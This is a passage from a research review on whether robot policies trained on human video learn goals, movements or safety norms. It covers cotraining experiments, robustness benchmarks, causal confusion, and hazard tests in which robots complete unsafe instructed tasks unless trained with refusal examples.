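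These large effects are good evidence that human video helps outside simulation and on more than toy problems. But a robot that copes with an unfamiliar cup might have learned what cups look like, how people grasp them or what people do with them, and we can't tell which from its success rate.

### Did the robot learn to sort eggs?

For the spice rack and the dresser, where the robot also had to move around, π0.5 described each step in words before acting on it. Kareer and colleagues trained the describing and acting stages with and without human video and tested all four combinations. The robot did best when both stages were trained with human video.

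When only the first stage had learned from people, the descriptions were right but the movements didn't always match them. Told to put the necklace in the jewelry box, the robot sometimes put it in the organizer for hair accessories. When only the second stage had learned from people, the descriptions were wrong. The policy kept generating the instruction to pick up a spice bottle long after the robot had done so, which blocked the rest of the task. The robot needed both to name the right goal and to know how to move.

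The robot didn't use the first stage when it sorted eggs, so whatever it had learned about sorting must have come through the part of the policy that predicts movements. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the robot may have acquired the goal of putting white eggs in the left carton and brown eggs in the right, or it may have learned to swing its arm right whenever it was holding something brown.

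The second possibility is already more than copying a fixed path, since the robot has to find each egg in the bowl and respond to its colour. But it falls short of a goal in the functional sense. Both versions would behave identically on the table where the robot learned, so an experimenter would have to change something:

- Move both cartons to the far left of the bowl. A robot that had only learned to swing right would release the brown eggs over the bare table.
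- Swap the white egg in the gripper for a brown one halfway to the carton. A robot with the goal should change direction.
- Put a few brown eggs in the left carton before the robot starts. A robot that wants the colours separated might take them out, or start putting brown eggs on the left.

The last test is the hardest to interpret. The people in the video presumably started with empty cartons, so a robot could have the goal of placing each egg correctly without the goal of correcting someone else's mistakes.

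Even without these tests, the result is encouraging for anyone hoping that robots will learn norms from video. The robot learned to put brown eggs on the right from a few hours of watching people do it, though the rule is as arbitrary as hanging cups with their handles to the left. However, this rule is visible in the finished cartons, unlike a norm about the route. The people also followed the sorting rule with every egg, whereas most trips across a kitchen involve no child.

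Before training on the human video, the robot placed eggs at random. Afterwards it still put about a fifth of them in the wrong carton, which would be a high error rate for a safety convention.

### Cooking videos and the last few centimetres

Kareer and colleagues asked people to repeat each task while keeping their hands in view of the camera. Everyday video is messier. The MIT-led study *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (Li, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) used 532 videos of people cooking naturally, recorded by a head camera and several cameras around the room. With the extra viewpoints, the researchers could locate hands in 3D much more accurately than with one camera.

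The robot's tasks, which had little to do with the cooking, were to lift a spatula, stack two bowls, pull a mug into a marked square, stand a mug upright, put a book on a shelf and pour beads from one bowl into another. Teleoperated demonstrations taught the robot what to do in each task, so the human video could help mainly with how to do it.

The researchers made 3,480 attempts on real robots, all with objects and backgrounds absent from the robot demonstrations. They varied how many settings those demonstrations covered, with 50 demonstrations per setting.

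| Settings covered by the robot demonstrations | Success with robot data alone | Success with human video added |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.0% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 32.5% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 66.1% |

With three settings, human video improved performance on all six tasks. With ten settings, it still helped on average, but the robot trained without it did slightly better at stacking bowls and standing mugs upright. So human video seems most useful when robot demonstrations are scarce.

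The researchers tested whether the human video had only taught the robot to recognise unfamiliar mugs and bowls by looking at how the robot failed without it. In some failures the arm never got near the object, which suggests that the robot didn't know where the object was. In others the arm reached the right area but missed by a few centimetres. On five of the six tasks, every failure was a near miss. Success on those five tasks was 82.8% with human video and 29.2% without, so the video must have fixed many of the near misses. The researchers conclude that it had taught the robot something about movement.

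They made this comparison only in settings where human video had helped a lot, so the gap overstates the typical benefit. A near miss could also result from poor vision, because a robot that misjudges the position of an unfamiliar handle by three centimetres will miss it however well it moves. On the sixth task, pouring, the robot trained without human video often failed to reach the bowl, and the analysis is inconclusive.

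Another of their experiments gives better evidence that robots learn movements from human video. They kept the videos the same but made the records of the hands less accurate, so any loss in success must have come from the hand data. When software estimated the hand positions from a single camera, the average success rate was 24.7%, compared with 41.5% with the accurate records. Adding artificial errors lowered success on two tasks from 48% to 30%, and larger errors lowered it to 20%. Accurate hand positions may also help a network learn where objects are, but they mainly record how people move.

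### Separate parts for separate bodies

The cooking videos helped much less when the robot's policy used the same components for human and robot actions. The robot then succeeded 17.5% of the time, only slightly more often than with no human video.

Suppose a mug appears in the same position in a human video and in a robot demonstration, and the policy represents the two scenes identically. A single component that turns this representation into an action has to produce the same action for both. But the person might hook a finger through the handle while the robot's gripper closes on the rim. The shared component could only produce something in between, which might suit neither body.

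Li and colleagues therefore gave each body its own small networks for reading and producing actions, but kept most of the policy shared. They also let the policy use the whole grid of image features. Compressing each image into one summary, as many earlier systems do, lowered the success rate to 14.7%.

Kareer and colleagues got good results without any of this, by treating the person as another robot. Their demonstrators worked in a more robot-like way, and π0.5 had already learned to control several bodies. The policy trained on cooking videos had no earlier robot training, so judging by the egg experiment, it should have gained nothing from the videos. Separate components may have made up for the missing pretraining, but neither team tested this directly.

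Pretraining is not always enough either. In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) started with a policy already trained on robots. They gave it robot demonstrations of picking up and placing a box, and human demonstrations of opening and closing, which those robot demonstrations did not include. Simply mixing the two kinds of data produced a score of zero on both opening and closing, and reduced the robot's score on picking and placing from 80.5 to 16.5 out of 100.

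A second version converted human and robot movements into the same format. It recovered most of the robot's ability to pick and place but still scored zero on opening and closing. In one failure, the robot carried out its familiar pick-and-place movement instead of the task that people had demonstrated.

The team's own method uses a shared code for actions, separate decoders for the two bodies, and extra training that ties what the camera sees to the position of the hand. The robot scored 50.7 for opening and 74.7 for closing with this method, while a policy trained only on the human demonstrations scored 36 and 22. The human-only policy went through roughly the right interaction but tended to fail as the hand made contact. So the human demonstrations supplied the new behaviour, and the robot data taught the policy how to carry it out with a robot's hand.

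In *WAM-TTT* (2026), models trained with human data mixed in also succeeded less often in familiar surroundings than models trained without it. Human video sometimes fails to teach robots even the task, so it may not teach them a norm either.

### Separating the goal from the movement

A few experiments come closer to showing which part of a human demonstration does the work. Some point towards movement.

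Park and colleagues pretrained a robot policy on pairs of videos of the same task and compared different ways of choosing the pairs. In simulation, a policy without this pretraining succeeded 40.9% of the time. Pairing each video with a random one of the same task gave 38.8%, so sharing a goal alone didn't help. Choosing partners whose hands also moved similarly raised success to 58.6%, and using several such partners for each video, including people from other collections, raised it to 68.3%. Most of the gain remained when the researchers scrambled half of the task labels.

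This doesn't show that policies can't learn goals from video. The model was trained to predict one person's movements from another's, and a partner who moves differently is little help with that, even if both people are washing dishes. The model may have learned to ignore such partners.

The policy also didn't need to copy the movement exactly. The researchers played the human examples at double speed, faster than the robot could follow, and their policy still succeeded 54.1% of the time. With ordinary pretraining on the same videos, the success rate was 30.3%, no better than with no pretraining. The policy must therefore have used something other than the examples' exact timing, perhaps the shape of the movement or the order of the steps.

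In *ImMimic*, Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025) also found that movement mattered. They trained a robot arm with four different grippers and hands, using 100 human demonstrations and only five robot demonstrations for each task. Their method blends matching moments from the human and robot demonstrations, and it worked better when they matched moments by how the hand moved than by how the scene looked. A more human-like hand didn't necessarily move more like a person's, because the way it was mounted on the arm also affected its movement. Each result comes from only ten attempts.

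In other experiments, robots benefited more from learning the outcome than the movement, especially when human and robot movements differed. In *EgoWAM*, Li and colleagues had a robot place a cup on a saucer. People usually held the cup from the side, but the gripper took it from the front. Behaviour cloning did worse with this human data than with robot data alone. Li and colleagues then trained the policy to predict how points in the scene would move in 3D. Using only these point movements from the human video worked better than using only the human actions, and using both worked best.

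The towel-folding experiment in *GHOST* (2026) separates goals from movements more cleanly. One part of the system learns from people which intermediate goals to aim for, and another part controls the robot. The controller had never trained on towels, yet the robot folded one successfully in 40% of attempts. When the researchers replaced the human demonstrations with 25 robot demonstrations, still used only to teach the choice of intermediate goals, success rose to 90%. The controller could evidently fold a towel when given the right goals, so much of the difficulty was in working out those goals from pictures of human hands.

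*Being-H0.5* (2026) reports a similar division. With few robot demonstrations, the best approach was to keep what the model had learned from people about the meaning of a scene and retrain the part that controls the robot's joints. This fits poorly with the near-miss analysis, which found that human movement transferred too. The two teams may mean different things by movement. A robot can learn from a person to approach a mug from above but still need robot data to learn how fast to turn each joint.

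The causal method from Zhang and colleagues doesn't establish whether robots learn goals or only movements from human video. Their robot succeeded in 94.00% of simulated attempts with human-video pretraining and 92.80% without it, a small difference. With the frames of the human videos shuffled, it succeeded in 92.94%, so most of the gain seems to come from the order of events. But shuffling hides both the path of the hand and which arrangement of objects came last, so it removes information about both the movement and the goal.

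Human video can teach robots both movements and goals. Movements transfer best when the robot can make similar ones, while predicted effects and intermediate goals still help when it can't. A norm about the route doesn't clearly belong with either, because it concerns movement, but a robot with different arms would have to move differently to follow it.

### Do the robot and the person look alike to the policy?

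Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied pretraining helps because it leads the policy to represent people and robots in the same way. To illustrate this, they fed images from human and robot recordings into each trained policy, averaged its first 200 output vectors for each example, and used a technique called t-SNE to plot each example as a dot in two dimensions. The human and robot dots formed separate groups for the policy without robot pretraining, and the groups overlapped more as pretraining became more varied.

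The t-SNE plots are suggestive but easy to overinterpret. t-SNE reduces hundreds of dimensions to two by keeping similar examples close together where possible, which distorts larger distances. Changing its settings can make the same data look more or less separated. Overlap and success also increased together, but more varied pretraining improves a policy in many ways, so the overlap could be a side effect.

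The overlapping dots might represent the same goal, the same movement or just the presence of eggs. Averaging the vectors discards much of the detail that would help distinguish these possibilities.

*HARP-VLA* (2026) measures the overlap directly by calculating the distance between its representations of human and robot videos of the same action. It also tests whether a human video can be used to find its robot counterpart among many others. Park and colleagues ran a similar search with their task-paired model, which ranked matching movements by other people and by unseen robots higher than the comparison models did.

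The team that taught a robot to open and close also increased the overlap directly, by adding a training term that reduced the measured gap between human and robot action codes from 3.81 to 1.53. The score on the new actions rose from 49.7 to 62.7. This is better evidence that overlap itself helps, although the extra term might have improved the codes in some other way. With the cooking videos, by contrast, a method that pulls human and robot representations together achieved only 16.6%, against 14.7% for a comparable policy without it. The gain may have been small because people and robots moved so differently in that data.

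A shared representation could help or hinder a robot in learning norms. A policy that doesn't distinguish a person's arm from the robot's might keep the detour around the child even though the robot could easily reach across. But it would be just as likely to keep a detour that the person took only because their arms were short.

### How much of the gain comes from the chosen data?

A comparison with the wrong baseline can mislead a developer into thinking a robot improved because its human training recordings were carefully selected. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Human-to-Robot Transfer Gains Come From?*, examined this in simulation, using 20 tasks such as opening a drawer or turning a tap. They first trained a network on human recordings, then transferred its central part to a robot policy and trained the policy on demonstrations by a scripted controller.

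Using all 40,000 human recordings led to an average success rate of 49.97%. Using only the 5,000 that seemed most relevant to the robot's tasks raised this by 4.29 percentage points. But using 5,000 chosen at random raised it by 3.69, so selecting for relevance added only 0.60 points.

Even these differences are uncertain. The researchers trained each version three times, and training on the same random set of recordings gave 58.8%, 55.4% and 46.8%. The 95% interval included zero in all 12 comparisons between versions. For the 0.60-point difference, the interval ran from about −13 to +14 points.

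They then tested two explanations of how human data might help. In one experiment, they had given the network a small module for each robot task, trained on the human recordings most relevant to that task. If the modules carried useful knowledge, giving each task the wrong module should have lowered the success rate, but the rate stayed at 46.9%. The long robot training that followed may have erased whatever the modules contained.

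In the other, they hid the exact positions of objects and targets from the robot, so that it had to rely more on its camera. They expected this to make human pretraining more valuable, but its benefit fell by 18 points in one training run and rose by one point in another.

These results don't show that human data is useless. The 12 comparisons couldn't test that, because every policy in them had trained on human recordings. In the camera experiment, human pretraining raised success in both runs when the robot could see the exact positions, by 6.4 and 2.3 points. The intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial benefit from careful selection.

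The variation between identical training runs matters more for the other studies. Kareer and colleagues' error bars, from 20 to 40 attempts, show how much a trained robot's score might vary by luck, but not how much it might change if they trained the robot again. A small network in simulation may vary more between runs than a large pretrained one. Still, the ten-point gain in clearing a table is smaller than the twelve-point spread between those three runs, while the 39-point gain on the spice rack is much harder to attribute to such variation.

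### What a success score leaves out

The people in the egg-sorting and tidying videos all knew they were making demonstrations. They repeated one short task at a time and kept their hands in view of the camera. Kareer and colleagues say that learning from passive recordings of everyday life will take more work. People performing for a camera may also be less likely to stop for a child or move a knife away from the edge of a counter, and a robot would need to see such behaviour to learn those norms.

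The robots' tasks were also short and mostly took place in a small area. A robot putting three bottles on a rack has few opportunities to endanger anyone while doing so.

The scores mainly measure where things ended up. In the egg task, the robot earned a point for each egg in the correct carton and one for closing each carton, and the published rules have no deduction for cracking an egg. The cooking-video experiment was stricter about some details, requiring the robot to hold the spatula by its handle and take the book without disturbing its stand. But the robot passed the pouring test if more than half of the beads landed in the larger bowl, even if the rest spilled.

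The robot that learned to open and close had two decoders for turning its action codes into movements, one trained on human data and one on robot data. With the human decoder, its hand moved at 7.4 centimetres per second, nearly three times as fast as with the robot decoder, yet the scores were almost the same, at 62.7 and 65.3. The robot had picked up something of the pace at which people work, but this showed only when its speed was measured separately.

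## What do robots do when the copied movement no longer works?

Several research groups have tested whether trained robots adapt when the scene changes. Most of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm. Each task comes with 50 teleoperated demonstrations, so policies tested this way have mostly learned the tasks from robot data rather than human video. The standard LIBERO test repeats the training tasks with the objects in almost the same places, and good policies now score above 95%.

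### Reaching for a bottle that isn't there

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined what produced such scores. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle, the arm still went to the bottle's usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot moved almost exactly as before.

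The empty grasp is the clearest sign of a copied movement, because nothing in the scene gave the robot a reason to grasp. This robot would lower the pan where the table used to be. Its response to an instruction made of random letters is weaker evidence, since nobody had trained the policy to do nothing when an instruction makes no sense.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the objects by measured amounts. Two policies, OpenVLA and π0, dropped to zero success once an object was moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units. The newer π0.5, which Kareer and colleagues later trained on human video, still succeeded sometimes when the object was moved up to about 0.4.

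In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and found that many hardly used the instruction. On one group of tasks, one of these models, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well without an instruction as with one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to keep picking up the soup. If a familiar scene nearly always came with the same task in training, a policy could predict the demonstrator's actions without using the instruction.

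A failure doesn't always show that a robot has copied a movement. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 15.8%, but a robot could be reaching for the right object and misjudge where it is. Their changes to the objects were more informative. For several models, adding unfamiliar clutter reduced success only slightly, while moving the target reduced it a lot. Those models could find the right place on a crowded table, but they seem to have learned the target's usual position better than they learned to recognize the target itself.

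### Which models still fail?

By late 2026, developers had largely fixed the problems with cameras, lighting and wording, but changes that require a different movement remain much harder. Fei and colleagues had already raised one model's score on tests with a moved camera from 55.6% to 92.8% by training it on more than 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations. *CogACT2* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own model, whose earlier training included some first-person human video, scored 94.6% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes.

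| Model | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus (camera, lighting, wording and so on) | LIBERO-PRO, objects relocated | LIBERO-PRO, new task in a familiar scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 82.2% | 0.9% | 22.9% |
| Flex-π | 98.5% | 88.6% | 11.8% | 5.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 84.4% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| CogACT2 | 99.4% | 94.6% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| Reasoning model trained by RL | 74.4% | 62.2% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

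The first four rows come from Liang and colleagues. LIBERO-Plus also shifts some target objects slightly. CogACT2 succeeded on 90.2% of those layouts, so it can adjust to small shifts, but it usually fails when objects move further or change places.

The last row comes from *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its model looks at the camera images, reasons in words and chooses where the gripper should go next, then looks again. It learned by RL in simulation, without demonstrations. It does worse than the others on the standard tasks but loses only 17 points when the objects or the task change. The paper also cites the published LIBERO-PRO results, in which π0.5 scores even lower, at 20.8% with swapped objects and 0.75% with a new task. The two sets of π0.5 figures differ widely, but π0.5 usually fails in both.

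The comparison can't show that demonstrations caused the rigidity, because the reasoning model is also about eight times as large as π0.5 and thinks at length before every move. Reducing its thinking cut its success on the standard tasks from 74.4% to 21.9%. The interface may also help, because when something blocks the arm, it stops short of its target and the model gets a new picture before choosing another move.

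After more training on two tasks in a second simulator, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never controlled. So a robot can adapt well without copying anyone. But the model's reward was 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, so only the instruction or its general knowledge could give it a reason to go around a child.

Some models still fail more often when the robot's hardware setup changes. In *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of such changes, moving the camera lowered π0.5's success rate from 98.4% to 75.2% on one group of tasks. On a different group, it lowered the success rate of another policy, LingBot-VA, from 95.0% to 36.4%.

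### One human video, a different kitchen

Meltzoff's children watched someone act and then had a turn themselves. The closest robot version is *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026), in which a policy receives a video of a person doing a task and must then do it in its own scene. The researchers changed that scene in four steps:

- At level 0, everything is where it was in the video, so copying the movement is enough.
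- At level 1, the same objects are in different places.
- At level 2, the objects look different but serve the same purpose. Loose tea leaves might replace a tea bag.
- At level 3, the robot has to reach the same end in another way, for example by filling a cup from a tap when the person used a teapot.

The policies were trained first on paired human and robot recordings of other tasks, then on ten demonstrations of each new task. In tests on real robots, where people judged success, four policies had an average success rate of 42% at levels 0 and 1, 39% at level 2 and 29% at level 3.

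The flat scores up to level 2 are weaker evidence that the policies learned goals than they appear, because the fine-tuning gave every level the same amount of supervision. A policy could have learned some of the new arrangements from robot demonstrations without inferring anything from the video. The robots also failed more than half the time even at level 0, so much of their difficulty had nothing to do with understanding what the person wanted. About two-thirds of the drop at level 3 came from one policy, XSkill, which fell from 56% to 29%.

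Without any demonstrations of the new task, the best policy in simulation succeeded 13% of the time. On real robots, XSkill succeeded 29% of the time. The four policies tested there that could use the video, either directly or through a written description, were again far from reliable.

The benchmark omits level 3 for a few tasks, such as handling hazardous liquids, where a substitute would be unsafe or hard to define. That is sensible for measuring task completion, but it excludes cases where a good learner would refuse the substitute.

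*SeeTraceAct* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prompts a robot arm with a single human video. The arm succeeded in 42.8% of attempts at six real tasks it had not trained on, compared with 33.3% for the best earlier method. But the scene in each video closely matched the robot's, so following the person's path would often have worked.

*HOST* (2026) describes an older family of methods that find the object in the robot's scene, work out a path to it and then replay that path without checking the scene again. The robot adapts only once, before it starts moving, so it would carry on even if a child walked up to the table partway through.

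At the other extreme, *NeuroCERIL* (Davis, Katz and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that infers goals from a written record of a simulated demonstration. It uses rules written by programmers, for example that someone who grasps an object, moves it and lets go probably wants it in the new place. Once the system has recognised that a person swapped two blocks, it can swap them by another method. This flexibility comes from the rules and from the record, which lists each move by its destination and so would leave out the soup-carrier's detour.

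### Learning the wrong reason for the right action

A policy can copy a demonstrator perfectly in training and still rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example of a policy that learns to drive from camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because the light is on in nearly every frame of braking, the policy can predict braking from the light. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never starts braking. A policy that couldn't see the dashboard would have to predict braking from other cues, such as a pedestrian ahead.

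More information can make a cloned policy worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that was also given the car's recent path predicted the human driver's actions better than a policy without it, but had about twice as many collisions.

Behaviour cloning estimates p(A | X), the probability of action A given everything the policy sees, X. Any cue that tends to accompany the action improves that estimate. The robot instead needs p(A | do(X)), which in causal inference notation is the probability that the demonstrator would take action A if someone set X by hand. Putting a pedestrian in the road makes a driver brake, but switching on the brake light by hand doesn't, even though the light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

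To fix this, De Haan and colleagues trained one network to drive using any subset of the cues. With n cues there are 2ⁿ subsets. To find the right one, the system either asks the expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead to different actions, or tries the subsets and compares the rewards. With a fixed collection of human video, there is no expert to ask, so the robot would need the rewards.

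The problem has several forms. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with policies that see what they have just done and learn to repeat it. In *See Once, Then Act*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar shortcut in a robot prompted with one video. During training, their model could predict each action from the correct actions before it while making little use of the demonstration. They prevented this by making it produce the whole sequence at once. A survey of the problem in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concludes that each form has needed either its own fix or costly new advice from an expert, and that none of these remedies has been shown to work on another form. It also notes that some researchers attribute the problem to feedback instead, in which a policy's small errors lead it into situations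 that the demonstrator never met.

A norm is especially easy to confuse in this way. If the child in the kitchen videos always sits in a red high chair, a policy could learn to steer the pan around red high chairs rather than children. Its movements would match those of every person in the training videos, but it would detour around an empty high chair and pass the pan over a child on a stool.

*CIVIL* (2025) addresses this by having teachers indicate what mattered to their decisions as well as what to do. The person carrying the soup could mark the child, but not the chair, as important to their decisions.

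### Do robots over-imitate?

Lyons and colleagues' explanation of over-imitation also involves a mistake about cause. They propose that children think the useless step helps get the toy out. The similarity to the brake light example is limited.

The child misunderstands what the action does, while the driving policy misidentifies what made the driver act. The policy need not represent what braking achieves, because behaviour cloning doesn't train it to predict that. The child wastes a little time but still gets the toy, whereas the policy leaves out a necessary action.

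A cloned policy also needs no mistaken belief to copy a useless step. If the demonstrators always tap the lid, predicting the tap lowers the training error just as predicting the opening does, so this training teaches over-imitation. A chimpanzee that can see inside a box has a reason to leave out useless poking, but behaviour cloning penalises a policy for omitting it whether the box is clear or opaque.

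Robots do seem to copy pauses. The survey of causal confusion describes driving policies that learn that a stopped car stays stopped, because a stationary car in the recordings is usually still stationary a moment later. Developers expect such problems and edit their recordings accordingly. Before training CogACT2, Liang and colleagues removed stretches of robot data with abrupt motion, redundant stillness or an unnecessary return to the starting position, though they tried to keep important moments.

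Cutting ordinary hesitations from human video in the same way would do no harm. But a person carrying soup may also stand still to let a child run past, and software that detects only motion could cut that pause too. Detours pose the same problem. The small humanoid robots in Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment copied an unnecessary detour because their programmers had specified when to copy one, while a cloned policy would copy it by default. Cleaning the data would make the robot more efficient, but it could remove a norm along with the habits.

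### Looking inside the policy

The tests so far evaluate a policy by what the arm does. A robot that reaches for where the bottle used to be might have no record of where the bottle is now, or it might have one and not use it. Better cameras or vision training would help only in the first case.

Fei and colleagues provide partial evidence from tests in which they blacked out the robots' cameras. With every camera blacked out, success fell to nearly zero, so the policies weren't simply replaying memorized movements without using vision. With only the outside camera blacked out, three policies still had success rates between 43% and 67%, using the camera on the robot's wrist. The policies apparently needed vision for the final approach, which fits a mixture of learning roughly where to go and using the image to finish the grasp.

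A more direct test would be to train a small network to read the bottle's position from the policy's internal numbers, then alter those numbers and see whether the arm's movement changes to match. If the network could read the position but altering the numbers didn't affect the movement, the policy would have the information without using it to act. For the instruction, one existing explanation is the idea behind a method called CofactVLA, that the large amount of visual information outweighs the instruction's few words.

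The *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (2021) tests a related ability, whether a model expects other agents to have goals. Modelled on infant experiments, it shows a model simple videos in which an agent repeatedly goes to one of two objects. The objects then change places. A model that has learned the agent's goal should be more surprised if the agent goes to the old place than if it follows the object. Both journeys take the same time, so the model can't use duration as a clue.

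Infants expect an agent to follow an object that has been moved. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which neural networks often predicted that the agent would return to the object's old location. This resembles a robot arm reaching for where the object used to be, although these networks were predicting another agent's movement, not controlling a robot. *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022) presents a model designed to reason about what an agent wants. Unlike behaviour cloning, such a model and NeuroCERIL both assume that behaviour has goals.

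Passing such a test would not show how a robot will act, because its policy could predict that a person will follow the bottle to its new position and still send the robot's own arm to the old one.

### Borrowing the child experiments

The child studies suggest tests that would be more informative about robots trained on human video than another success rate. The last column gives the closest robot experiment to each test and how it differs.

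| Test | Copier of the movement | Copier of the goal alone | Copier of the goal and the norm | Closest robot experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt: a person tries to open a jar, but their hand keeps slipping | Slips off the lid | Opens the jar | Opens the jar if that is allowed | Robots have watched a person complete a task, then tried it with other objects |
| Head touch: a person presses a switch with an elbow, with hands full or free | Uses the nearest thing it has to an elbow | Uses its gripper | Keeps the odd method only if there seems to be a rule behind it | Small humanoids copied an unforced detour, but from another robot and by a programmed rule |
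| Transparent box: one step visibly does nothing | Repeats the step | Skips it | Repeats it only if it is part of how the task ought to be done | Driving and game policies have had misleading cues, but not useless steps |
| Ghost display: the jar opens by itself | Has no movement to copy | Opens the jar | Opens the jar, but can't learn from this how a person ought to do it | Robots have learned from an object's path in a human video, plus one pose of the hand |
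| Child moved or absent | Makes the old detour | Takes the easiest route | Keeps the pan clear of the child, and goes straight if there is none | Simulated robots have faced moved objects, but with no person to protect |

The robots in the first and fourth rows learned partly from human video. None of these experiments runs the child's version in full.

Testing whether a robot can infer a goal from a failed attempt would need care. A policy cloned only from failed attempts would learn to fail, so researchers would have to train it on successful tasks and then show it a failed attempt as a prompt. A robot that passes the test could still be dangerous if it treats every interrupted movement as a failed attempt. If a person started to swing a pan over a child, noticed and pulled back, the robot would finish the swing.

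For the transparent box, the researchers should vary whether the policy has seen the task done without the useless step. If every training video includes the step, a policy may repeat it only because it can't do the task any other way. The researchers could also test whether the policy registers an error when someone leaves the step out, as Keupp and colleagues did with children.

The test in the last row can be run without a child. Experimenters could seat a doll or a simulated figure on the near side or the far side, or leave it out, and vary the type of chair, while recording how close the pan comes to the figure. They would have to make the route over the figure the quickest one and confirm that the arm can reach that far. Otherwise a robot whose arms are too short to pass the pan over the figure would appear to have learned the norm.

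## Do demonstrations of safe behaviour teach a robot what is unsafe?

A test with a doll could show whether a robot has learned to keep hot soup away from people, but it is harder to see how the robot could learn this from videos of people who always do it. Behaviour cloning doesn't distinguish actions that people avoided from actions they had no occasion to take. For example, nobody in the videos hands a baby a knife, but perhaps nobody hands a baby a whisk either. A method that infers constraints would at least check which omissions are surprising.

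Ordinary footage also contains few situations where a safety convention matters. For *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) took random frames from videos of everyday tasks, recorded by robots and by people wearing head cameras. The frames showed harmless homes and offices, so the researchers edited in hazards, such as a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on a table. A robot trained on the original footage would have had little chance to see how people behave around such hazards.

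### The same movement with a toy or a knife

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots trained only on safe demonstrations avoid hazards. It used pairs of simulated scenes that require the same movement but differ in whether that movement is acceptable. One pair involves handing a baby a toy or a knife, and another involves putting a power bank on a tray or a stove. If a robot can hand over the toy but fails to hand over the knife, clumsiness is a poor explanation for the failure.

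The researchers trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them on those tasks and on the hazardous task paired with each. They also recorded how often a robot got to the point of causing the hazard, for example by bringing a fork right up to a socket, whether or not it then finished the task. The table gives averages over the ten pairs.

| Model | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed | Hazardous tasks taken to the brink |
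|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7% | 6% | 13% |
| VLA-Adapter | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| NORA | 28% | 23% | 50% |
| π0 | 36% | 33% | 61% |

Early in training, the models rarely completed most tasks, whether safe or hazardous. As they got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the hazardous ones. The largest exception was microwaving an egg, where NORA reached the point just before the hazard in 8% of attempts, compared with 48% for the matching safe task. The gap could reflect caution, but eggs are also awkward to grip.

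Developers usually want this kind of generalisation. The robot learned to bring the named object to the named place, and could do so with an object it had not practised on. It had acquired something like a goal, but no norm to restrict that goal.

One objection is that the instructions explicitly ask for the harmful result, so the test measures whether a robot refuses an order. The demonstrations always showed a robot doing what it was told, so they included no examples of refusal. In the soup example, by contrast, the instruction is harmless and the danger comes from the route.

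Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, also tested harmless instructions. In 34 of their 91 hazardous scenes, the danger is apparent only from the picture, as when the instruction is to close the microwave and a cat is sitting in the path of the door. They trained three VLAs further on 540 scripted demonstrations that contained no hazards. Babies and pets appeared in the training scenes, but only with harmless objects such as toy cars, so the robots had seen demonstrations of safe behaviour near them.

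This training increased the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm from 19.0% to 34.6% for π0.5, from 2.0% to 13.8% for π0 and from 1.1% to 11.0% for OpenVLA. In scenes where only the picture revealed the danger, the newly trained π0.5 caused harm half the time. The three models still failed at most tasks, which partly explains why their harm rates weren't higher. The only VLA that ever kept still was the original OpenVLA, which did so in 4.4% of episodes but also completed none of the safe tasks.

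These scenes have no safe way to carry out the instruction, so the robot's only safe choice is to leave the microwave open. Someone carrying soup past a child has the easier option of going around. A robot might learn to take such detours from enough examples without learning to refuse, and these results don't rule that out.

### Adding examples of refusal

Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with π0 on a real robot arm, using a disconnected power strip, an unlit cigarette and a soft mannequin as the baby. They then trained a second version with added examples of refusal, in which the robot begins to approach the objects but returns to its resting position before the dangerous part. They ran 100 trials of each instruction.

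| Task | Safe version, no refusal examples | Hazardous version, no refusal examples | Safe version, with refusal examples | Hazardous version, with refusal examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing something to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Inserting something into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discarding a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mixing cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
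| Discarding valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

The 0.4% average corresponds to two completed hazards in 500 trials, and the robot still did the safe tasks about as well as before. In simulation, refusal examples lowered π0's rate of completed hazards from 33% to 4%.

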